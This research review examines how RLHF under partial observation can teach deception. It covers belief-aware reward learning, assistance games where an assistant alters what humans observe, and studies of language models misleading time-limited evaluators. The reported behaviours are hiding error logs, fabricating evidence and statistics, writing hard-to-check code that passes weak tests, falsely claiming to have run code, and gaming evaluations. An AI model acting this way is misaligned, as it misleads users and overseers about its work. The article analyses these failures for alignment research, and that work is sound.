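| Setting | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5 | Hide errors (3) | Hide errors (3) | Normal logging (3.5) |
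| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_hide = 0.9 | Normal logging (−2.5) | Stop after the drivers (1) | Stop after the drivers (1) |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.9 | Skip NumPy (0) | Default logging (2) | Default logging (2) |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.1 | Verbose logging (1.5) | Default logging (2) | Default logging (2) |

The belief-aware version found the best policy in three of the four settings, and within each setting all ten training runs gave the same result. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure to the ambiguity in the CUDA example, where training can settle on a return function that predicts the choices but isn't G. The other CUDA setting had the same ambiguity, and they attribute the success there to luck. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy successes, and even those depended on giving the algorithm the labeler's exact belief.

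The correction also leaves the labeler as mistaken as before. In the second CUDA setting, the belief-aware agent stops after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the labeler suspects a hidden failure and values the result at −4.4. The labeler values the agent from standard RLHF at −2.5, so a developer who asked the labeler to compare the two agents would conclude that the correction had made things worse.

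Ambiguity can also make the correction harmful. Lang and colleagues construct an example in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF. They suggest looking for algorithms that act conservatively when several return functions fit, but they do not provide one.

### Errors in the assumed belief

Nobody knows a labeler's belief exactly, but Theorem 5.4 bounds the effect of small errors when there is no ambiguity. If the assumed belief differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the error in the inferred return is at most ρ times the size of G times a factor that depends on the true belief. This also limits how much true value the resulting policy can lose. But the factor can be large if that belief comes close to leaving an ambiguity.

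The NumPy example shows how much the factor matters. The algorithm divides the labeler's extra value for a silent log by the assumed p_default. If the true p_default is 0.1, the extra value is 0.5. Assuming 0.13 instead gives an estimate of 0.5 / 0.13, or about 3.85, for a silent installation worth 5. A verbose installation is worth 4, so the agent goes back to producing verbose logs. If the true p_default is 0.9, the extra value is 4.5, and dividing by any probability gives at least 4.5, so the agent chooses default logging no matter how wrong the assumed belief is. A suspicious labeler's choices barely reflect the value of silent work, so the algorithm has to magnify a small signal, which also magnifies its error.

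An algorithm can't estimate the belief from the same choices, so information about it has to come from somewhere else. An extra value of 4.5, for example, could mean a belief of 0.9 and a NumPy value of 5, or a belief of 0.45 and a NumPy value of 10. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that no algorithm can learn both how a person chooses and what the person values without further assumptions.

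### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, replaces the labeler's probabilities over complete trajectories with a list of features and a number for how strongly each seems to the labeler to be present. A feature might be that a piece of code is simple or that it contains a vulnerability. The labeler's view is again partial, either because the labeler can't see part of an episode or, more broadly, because they see all of it but don't understand it, as with a long mathematical proof. The learned return function receives the complete trajectory.

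Each feature has a fixed value to the labeler. The true return of a trajectory is the sum of these values weighted by how strongly each feature is present, while the labeler's score weights them by how strongly each feature seems to be present. To keep the mathematics simple, the main analysis assumes that labelers report these scores as numbers instead of choosing between two trajectories.

In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories, and the features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The algorithm knows how strongly Alice perceives each feature in each story:

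| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Four scores give four equations for four unknown values, and the only solution is −2, 2, 1 and −1. This means Alice likes non-linear and scary stories and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. The algorithm can now score any story whose features it can identify.

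Theorem 2.11 shows that true returns can be recovered from the labeler's scores if the actual features of every possible trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the features the labeler perceives in the available examples. A trajectory's true return is then the same weighted sum of the labeler's scores for those examples. The labeler does not have to perceive everything correctly, but the algorithm has to know what the labeler perceives.

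In a second example, an evaluator rates four blocks of code, one of which contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. The scores therefore carry no information about how bad a vulnerability is, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits them perfectly. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the other one. Lang and Forré conclude that labelers need to recognize each kind of problem at least some of the time. This is a much weaker requirement than recognizing it every time, but it isn't met for problems that no labeler could ever detect.

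Prior knowledge about what people value can also remove ambiguity. Lang and Forré show this with a simplified version of the robot hand. A hand moves around a two-by-two grid and has to press a button. The evaluator sees the grid only from below, so a hand directly above the button looks the same as a hand on it. The algorithm is given that only pressing can earn a reward and that rotating or mirroring the scene doesn't change the reward. Some views can only come from pressing while the hand is diagonally opposite the button, which reveals the reward for that. Other views then reveal the reward for pressing from a neighboring square. By symmetry, pressing from the square above the button must earn the same reward, so the algorithm can subtract its contribution from the views where the hand appears to be on the button, which leaves the reward for pressing when the hand is actually there.

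This fails without the assumption of symmetry. A reward function could add 1 for pressing in one position and subtract 1 for pressing in its mirror image without changing the evaluator's feedback.

### Using a language model as the belief model

Nobody has a complete list of the features labelers care about. Lang and Forré show that an exact list is unnecessary if the algorithm's model covers the labeler's true one, meaning it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model can. If the covering model has no ambiguity, any return function it fits to the feedback is the true one. But a more flexible model can have more ambiguity than the true one, and never has less.

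They propose using the internal activity of a large pretrained network as the list of features, citing evidence that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in that activity. Developers would feed the network what the labeler saw and train a linear function of its activity to predict the labeler's feedback. They would then feed the network the complete trajectory and apply the same function to the resulting activity.

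If the labeler's only disadvantage is missing information, the procedure differs from standard RLHF only in that the reward model is trained on the labeler's view instead of the complete trajectory. For the robot hand, it would learn from the same camera images as the evaluators and receive the position of the fingers only later. This stops it from learning that people approve of an empty hand. But it then has to score a kind of input it never received in training. The proof that it will score these inputs correctly assumes that its features match the labeler's and that the examples are varied enough.

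If labelers also misunderstand what they see, a capable network would have to reproduce their misunderstandings. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A network can imitate a mistaken person in its output while its internal activity still reflects the truth. The linear function would then attach the labeler's approval to the wrong features. The paper includes no experiment.

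### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A labeler who sees and understands an entire clip can still misjudge how well the agent will perform after training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A labeler who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer a clip of the cliff road. But if the trained car steers imprecisely, copying that clip could send it over the edge.

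Like the earlier work on regret, the model assumes that labelers score each action by its advantage, or how much better the action is than the agent's usual behavior in that situation. The earlier work calculated the advantage for an agent that behaves optimally from then on, whereas Dandekar and colleagues calculate it for the policy that the labeler imagines.

The best belief for a labeler is the one whose resulting preferences produce the best trained policy. For an agent with limited abilities, that is usually not the belief that the agent will behave perfectly. The paper's Theorem 4.3 shows that if the labeler misjudges the long-run value of one action in one state by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in value, where γ is the discount factor, the weight on each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, a misjudgment of 1 lowers the policy's value by at most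 10. The theorem assumes noiseless preferences between single steps and a policy that stores a separate decision for every state, so it does not apply directly to neural networks.

The team tested less idealized conditions by training agents to cross a small grid with cliffs. Each agent took a random action some fraction of the time, and a simulated labeler assumed a value for that fraction, which could be wrong. The table gives average returns.

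| Randomness the labeler assumed | Agent with 0% | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when the labeler assumed the correct level of control, but the agent with 10% randomness did better when the labeler assumed perfect control. The largest losses came from underestimating the agent with perfect control, so it is not safe to assume low ability by default.

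Dandekar and colleagues also ran a study in which people compared 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but in one clip of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. The team recruited 259 people and, after attention checks, analyzed responses from 46 in each group.

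People who had watched the crash leaned more toward the safer clips than people who had watched good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairings of one person from each group, the crash viewer leaned further toward safety 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video, and the analysis included only answers given with the highest confidence. Watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, but the participants' written comments suggest this isn't the whole explanation, because crash viewers described the car's own skills less favorably.

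The study suggests that a labeler's beliefs can change, so measuring them once is not enough for belief-aware training. A single video was enough to shift people's preferences. Dandekar and colleagues recommend regularly showing labelers typical behavior from the current policy to make their beliefs more accurate. They warn that a selection of flattering clips would shift preferences just as easily.

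### When the learner has the partial view

Zolnouri and Cayci study the opposite problem. In their model, the learning algorithm cannot observe the true state of the environment. It estimates the state from a history of observations and actions, using a model of the environment that it has learned from data. The labels, by contrast, follow the probabilities that someone with a perfect model would infer from the same history. No labeler is deceived, and the errors come from the algorithm's inexact estimates. (If the labels depended on facts outside the shared history, those facts would be hidden context, which is subject to a separate impossibility theorem.)

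An error in the learned model distorts the algorithm's estimate of the state at each step. The distorted estimates change the features that the algorithm assigns to each trajectory, so the reward model fits the labels to the wrong features. Since each estimate builds on the one before, the errors could grow without limit over a long episode.

Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded if the environment forgets its past quickly enough. Their condition is

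α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Here κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the same action is taken in two different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from two different states overlap. Both use the worst case, and 1 means complete overlap. The average error in the state estimate is then at most 1 / (1 − α) times the error that the learned model introduces in one step. This bound is twice the one-step error if α is 0.5, and ten times if α is 0.9.

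This condition excludes some of the cases where memory matters most. A cup shut in a drawer stays there, and an empty drawer stays empty, so the two states have no next state in common if the robot leaves the drawer alone. That makes κ_P zero and α at least 1, whatever the observations. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition may be too strict for nearly deterministic environments. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an algorithm might still track the cup accurately, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

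Their main result, Theorem 6.9, bounds the error in the learned reward by the sum of three terms:

- **Sampling error**, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.
- **Belief mismatch**, which comes from the algorithm's inexact estimates of the state.
- **Regularization**, which comes from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons say little about some features.

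Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the sampling error but does not reduce the other two terms. With the adjustment that Zolnouri and Cayci choose, they together scale with the square root of the average error in the state estimates. Once the number of comparisons is large relative to 1 divided by that error, more labels barely improve the guarantee. A better model of the environment does improve it, and the model can be learned from trajectories without preference labels. Their procedure for learning the model needs a starting estimate that is already close to the truth.

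The bound also becomes very loose for long episodes, because the sampling and mismatch terms are divided by a number that can shrink exponentially with the episode's length. The number shrinks because large differences in return make choices nearly certain, and such choices give little information about the exact size of the difference. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which errors more labels can reduce than for predicting how large the errors will be.

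## When the agent can change what the person observes

In the models so far, what a labeler sees depends only on the state of the environment. The agent in the CUDA example can hide an error message only by reaching a state whose log lacks it. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out agents that report to people on their own work. Their example is a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that the assets are growing.

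This is a small formal change, because a formal model could include the text of a report in the state, but it has a larger effect on what the labeler can infer. Optics determines how a camera image depends on the scene, whatever the agent does, while only the agent's policy determines how a report depends on the facts. Training can change that policy, so the same sentence can become evidence of something different.

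Suppose the assets gain 1 or lose 1 with equal probability. The owner always believes a reported loss, and believes a reported gain with probability 0.9. A reported gain then looks worth 0.8 and a reported loss −1, so the observed value is −0.1 for honest reporting and 0.8 for always reporting a gain. Both policies have a true value of 0, because the report doesn't affect the assets. A reward model that had learned the true return would therefore give the agent no reason to be honest, though it would discourage faking a grasp, since that means giving up a real one.

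Honesty starts to matter when the owner uses the report to make a decision, such as whether to sell. The standard theory of RLHF doesn't include such decisions, because in it the labeler only picks the better trajectory.

### Two players with one goal

In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant both act and share a reward function, but only the human knows what it is, so the assistant has to infer it from what the human does. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies the version in which each player may see only part of the state.

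At each step, both players act, the state changes, and each player receives a separate observation. The observations follow a distribution

O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A),

where s′ is the new state, a_H and a_A are the two actions, and o_H and o_A are what the human and the assistant see. Because a_A is one of the inputs, two actions that leave the world in the same state can leave the human with different views of it. Both players then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), where θ stands for the preferences that only the human knows. An optimal policy pair is a pair of policies that together earn the highest expected total reward.

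RLHF fits into this framework as a game in which the human sees pairs of trajectories and can only choose between them. Letting the human act on what they learn can reverse the assistant's incentive to hide errors. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human declines and both players get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a success. This raises the average payoff to 0.5, so the optimal assistant turns logging on even though the log reveals its failures.

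### What counts as interference

An action interferes with observations if some other action has the same effect on the state and the reward but gives the human a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second from the first by discarding or scrambling information, but couldn't produce the first from the second. For example, a full log is more informative than the same log with the errors deleted. An assistant that is too busy to write a report isn't interfering, because writing one would not have the same effect on the state and the reward.

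Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy and how the game works can still form accurate probabilities. This human allows for the possibility that errors are missing from what they see, so interference makes them less certain but not systematically wrong. A human who doesn't know the policy can be systematically wrong.

The assistant has no private information if the human's observations determine everything the assistant observes. In that case, Theorem 4.2 shows that some optimal policy pair involves no interfering actions. The assistant has nothing to convey, so removing information doesn't help. The paper then describes three reasons why an assistant with the human's goals might still interfere.

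### Hiding options to pass on knowledge

A human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA and will install one of them. Only some are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones, but it can only remove entries from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a human who picks at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, the human always succeeds. In this game, the assistant interferes with what the human observes in every optimal policy pair, and the human can treat the shortened list as if it were complete.

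This only appears to contradict a classic theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision maker worse off on average. The theorem holds because a person can always ignore what they learn, but it applies to one person facing a passive source of information, and the assistant isn't passive. Forcing the assistant to show the full list would also take away its only means of passing on what it knows.

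Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by applying the definition to whole policies. A person who sees a single shortened list, and doesn't know why entries are missing, has lost information. But if they know that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they learn from the list which versions are compatible. The assistant's individual action therefore counts as interference, but its policy does not.

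Theorem 4.7 shows that some optimal policy pair always avoids interference at the policy level. The proof uses the same idea as the classic theorem. If an assistant switches to a more informative policy, the human can privately scramble the extra information, act as before and lose nothing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) similarly finds that more information or communication never lowers the players' shared payoff in optimal play.

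Giving the human more information can still change the assistant's behavior in unwelcome ways. Garber and colleagues study an assistant that can act, shut itself down or wait for the human's decision, and show that it sometimes waits less often when the human is better informed. They also show why an assistant might act without waiting. In their example, the human knows which version of an operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version a file-deleting program was written for. On the wrong system, a program written for the older version does little harm, but one written for the newer version crashes the computer. Always waiting for the human's approval scores an average of 1, while running the older type of program without asking and waiting only with the newer type scores 1.75.

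### When the assistant can simply say so

The CUDA assistant wouldn't need to remove anything if it could tell the human which versions work. By Theorem 4.5, an unlimited channel from the assistant to the human makes interfering actions unnecessary. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference in practice, because messages take time to read and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

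A message also has to be credible. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The floor operator can't see this and thinks each retrieval has a 30% chance of being hazardous. A safe retrieval is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840, so the operator calculates an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and lets the robot proceed.

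The robot can ask for oversight, which lowers the payoff by 100. If the operator sticks to the 30% estimate even when the robot asks, asking achieves nothing, so the robot stays silent and goes ahead with a retrieval it knows is harmful. If the operator instead takes a request as proof of a hazard, the robot asks and the operator stops it. With Tong's numbers, treating requests this way raises the average payoff by 96 per retrieval compared with never asking. The robot has the same goal in both cases, so its silence about the bracket shows only that it expected the operator not to act on a warning.

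### Interfering to learn what someone wants

The second reason for interference is more troubling. Suppose a human chooses between two computers in a cluster, both built around ordinary processors (CPUs), one from Intel and one from AMD. The human cares a little about the brand and a lot about whether a machine is optimized for CPUs or for graphics processors (GPUs). Later, the assistant must choose between a CPU machine and a GPU machine on the human's behalf.

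The first choice is worth 1 if the human gets the preferred brand, and the later one is worth 10 if the assistant picks the preferred type. If the assistant shows the two machines accurately, the human picks the preferred brand, but the assistant learns nothing about whether the human wants a GPU and has to guess later. This gives 1 + 5 = 6 on average if the human is equally likely to prefer either type. If the assistant makes one of the machines look like a GPU machine, it can learn the preferred type from the human's choice. The human then gets the preferred brand only half the time, but the average total rises to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

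An optimal pair without interference exists here too, but it requires the human to use the choice as a code, such as picking the first machine to signal a preference for GPUs. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, and prove that a two-way communication channel removes the need for such a code. Asking would be the obvious solution for one decision, but they have in mind assistants that make many decisions and would have to ask constantly.

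Someone who doesn't know the assistant's policy would believe there is a GPU machine when there isn't. The formal definition treats this fabrication the same as a shortened list, although most people would object far more to the fabrication.

### Helping someone who chooses imperfectly

The third reason applies even when neither side has private information. Suppose a human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual page, which reveals the exact values, or a short summary, which reveals only which setting is better. A perfectly rational human would choose correctly with either one and get 4 on average.

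A Boltzmann-rational human makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. With β = 1, someone who has read the manual chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. Someone who has read the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 and chooses it 98% of the time. The average value is therefore 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

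The gain is small and depends on β. At β = 0.5, the manual does better than the summary, 3.71 to 3.52. Emmons and colleagues prove that a sufficiently erratic chooser never does better without the extra information. They introduce the example by noting that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but their calculation doesn't include misreading. The summary wins only because it hides low stakes, which would make this kind of chooser careless. The paper includes no human subjects, so it doesn't test whether real people behave this way.

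### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding information has both a benefit and a cost. Each of five products has two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees only the first attribute, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some products. The assistant can't send messages, but it can hide products, which effectively removes them from the choice. For any given number of products to hide, the assistant does best to hide those with the lowest second attributes, counting the ones it can't see as 0.5. The human then chooses among the remaining products by applying the Boltzmann rule to their first attributes.

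The team ran 30,000 trials for each setting, with β between 0.01 and 100, and presented the payoffs as curves. The rules of the game also determine exact averages for a human who picks at random (β near 0) and one who always picks the highest visible attribute (very large β):

| Human's choice | Second attributes the assistant sees | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
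| Random | 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Highest visible | 0 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Highest visible | 2 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| Highest visible | 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

These values match the pattern in the simulations. With a human who picks at random, the assistant should hide four products, which leaves the choice to the assistant. With a careful human, it should hide nothing if it has no private information and hide more products as it learns more, but never so many that the human can't use their own knowledge. If the assistant could instead tell a rational human all five of the second attributes, the average value would be higher still, at 1.48.

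The simulation tests only one very simple game, and its result for erratic humans doesn't hold even in the paper's other example. Erratic humans benefit most from interference in the product game, but they do better with the full page in the manual example.

### What a labeler can infer from an omission

Missing information therefore doesn't prove that an agent has a bad objective. An assistant might leave test results out of its report because they are irrelevant or because they make its work look bad. Emmons and colleagues expect real assistants to interfere for a mixture of good and bad reasons, and suggest disclosing when interference occurs and letting users override it.

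Labelers have difficulty telling why an assistant left something out. Whether a shortened list informs or misleads depends on the rule the assistant uses to shorten it. That rule is a property of the policy, but a labeler in RLHF compares individual episodes. If a helpful omission and a harmful one produce the same report, they get the same score, and a reward model trained on those scores rewards both.

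One policy might leave out routine details but report every failure, while another leaves out the failures too. As with the fake grasps, training favors the second policy, which scores higher because more of its reports look clean (deceptive inflation), even if the labelers only wanted to reward brevity.

Penalizing every omission would create the opposite problem, punishing the assistant that filters the CUDA list and favoring one that overwhelms its user with logs. If labelers could open the omitted material, they could distinguish the two policies, at least in the episodes where they did.

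### Optimal assistants and trained ones

A serious objection to applying these theorems to existing systems is that the assistant in them maximizes the human's true reward, whereas RLHF trains a policy to maximize predicted approval. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents this difference as a main advantage of assistance games, because an assistant gains nothing by fooling someone whose approval isn't its objective. On this view, the benevolent motives belong to an idealized assistant that nobody has built, and they don't excuse a chatbot that hides its errors.

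The theorems also assume a lot about both players. An optimal human responds correctly to the assistant's policy, and in the CUDA list and product games the assistant benefits from knowing how the human will respond. Lang and colleagues' model uses a similar idealization, in which the labeler knows the exact policy. Finding an optimal pair of policies is also intractable in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, but their general guarantee is relative to about 63% of the best achievable reward. The assistant in that paper also sees only the human's actions, so it has no private information to convey.

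Practical work has so far avoided this difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. It reduced a simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158. But both players see the blocks, and only the goal is hidden from the assistant, so the experiment doesn't test interference. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) notes that assistance games had not yet been applied to modern language-model agents and proposes a way to apply them.

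The objection is convincing about motives. If RLHF produced an assistant that hides things, the theorems give no reason to think it hides them for the user's benefit. But the problem for labelers doesn't depend on the assistant's motives. Filtering a list of software versions helps the user whether the assistant does it because it shares the user's goals or because users approved when their installations worked. Emmons and colleagues point out that deciding to filter can be easy even when it is hard to work out which versions are compatible. A policy can therefore learn useful omissions from ordinary feedback without solving the game, and labelers who reward those omissions still need a way to check what else is missing.

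## Evidence from language models judged on what evaluators can see

The evidence so far comes mostly from proofs and from simulations in which a program replaces the labeler. Testing the theory on people requires tasks where researchers know the right answer but evaluators have trouble checking it. In an early study of this kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters each, and asked people to judge the models' work from before and after RLHF.

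### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already decided which answer was correct. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), which run the program on chosen inputs and check its output against the expected result.

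For the reading task, the team hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage on screen. For the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and no evaluator knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Evaluators counted as approving an output if they rated it more than 50% likely to be correct.

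These evaluators could judge better than the people watching the robot hand because they had access to the whole passage. But reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so most evaluators probably left most of the passage unread.

RLHF raised approval in all three experiments, but correctness barely changed. Two of the experiments used the same reading task with different reward models. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

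| Experiment | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first experiment, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The scoring may exaggerate their error rate because it counted "unsure" as disapproval, which was an error whenever the output was correct. The trained model shows deceptive inflation when compared with the initial model rather than the best possible one.

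Evaluators of the reading task used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and evaluators of the programs spent slightly longer on those written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more errors after RLHF, which means the change wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

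Another possibility is that reinforcement learning makes models more persuasive whatever they are rewarded for. To check this, the team also trained models with rewards for actual correctness, which meant giving the correct answer in the reading task and passing every unit test in the programming task. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards. Since the models had some room to improve, limited ability can't be the whole explanation either.

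Part of this behavior came from earlier training. The models already fabricated evidence before RLHF, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and their arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the fabrications were more convincing and the arguments more consistent. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

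The study can't separate the effects of lack of time from those of lack of skill, because everyone judging a given task had the same time limit and Wen and colleagues didn't compare stronger and weaker evaluators.

### What the reward model never received

The information gap in training was different from the one the evaluators faced. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the study's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. A reward model with those inputs can learn which arguments tend to sound right, but it can't check them against the passage.

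The labels for the task-specific reward model came from an earlier study of AI debate, whose judges also could not see the full passage. But they had other aids, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The reward model received neither the passage nor the marks, so an invented quotation could score as well as a real one.

The policy also lacked information, because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the questions were no longer answerable. With little chance of finding the right answer and no reward for finding it, the policy could improve mainly by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code themselves, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

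They then fixed the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both networks the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but again shortened or withheld the passages. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the predicted reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, while the new model or prompts were enough to remove the original decline.

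In a reply to the critique, members of the original team said they had withheld the passage deliberately to imitate a person with no time to check a long article. They also said shortened inputs are common in practice. This is a reasonable defense of the experiment as a simulation of poor supervision, but it changes what the result shows. The evaluators with three minutes judged only the finished models, and the people who supplied the task-specific labels had no time limit. The training signal came from a reward model that lacked the passage.

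There is still evidence that persuasion learned from such a reward model can work on people who do have the passage. Chandna and colleagues ran no human evaluations and retrained only one of the three setups, so they haven't refuted that. But their results make it doubtful that the effect would be as large, or appear at all, if the reward model received the passage too.

### Tests and graders as labelers

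The programming result holds up better. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

During training, Wen and colleagues scored programs with automatic tests instead of a person or a learned reward model. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with evaluators' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). Evaluators' judgments had a correlation of only 0.49 with true correctness.

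Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed an evaluator's first test. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never encountered those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests. The initial model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find because the code was more clearly organized.

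After RLHF, the model's programs tended to have fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made evaluators rely more on testing. The two tests did not measure readability, so the programs could have become harder to read even if training did not reward obscurity.

In this task, the comparison with the true criterion comes close to isolating the effect of the labeler's view, because the only intended change to the reward was that a program had to pass every test instead of two. With that change, correctness improved, and evaluators' confidence became better calibrated to the programs' actual correctness.

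An automated test is a labeler with a fixed observation function. It scores a program only by its output on chosen inputs, so any two programs with the same outputs on those inputs get the same reward. Adding tests covers more inputs but still gives only a partial view of the program. A fixed test also lacks a person's ability to become suspicious when a program passes too easily.

The same problem affects language models that grade other models' answers. Li and colleagues attribute deceptive behavior in agents to evaluation that mainly covers the final outcome and doesn't check the agents' reasoning, tool use and side effects. A grader that receives only the final answer can reward the work behind it only to the extent that it improves the answer.

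Suppose a model answers a numerical question correctly 95% of the time if it runs code and 70% of the time if it guesses. One grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another uses the same scores but adds 0.1 whenever the model says it ran code, because the claim makes the answer look more reliable.

| Behavior | Reward for correctness only | Reward with credit for the claim |
|---|---|---|
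| Run the code and say so | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Guess and admit it | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Guess and claim to have run the code | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Both graders favor using the code tool while it works. If it breaks, the model can only guess. The first grader then scores honesty and fabrication equally, while the second rewards a false claim.

False claims can originate in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and persist because the grader has only partial information. Human writing contains many reports of people checking things, and a model may imitate them. If a grader can't distinguish a real check from an imaginary one, its scores don't discourage the habit.

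Models also sometimes try to exploit the scoring system itself. The Decoder reported that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found OpenAI's o3 gaming the scoring in about 1–2% of test cases. That figure covers attempts to exploit or bypass evaluations, not false reports to users.

### Claims of work that never happened

A user who reads only a chatbot's answer usually can't tell whether the chatbot ran code or searched the web. More reading time wouldn't help, because the evidence is in a log the user doesn't have. Developers and outside testers who have the log can compare it with what the model says.

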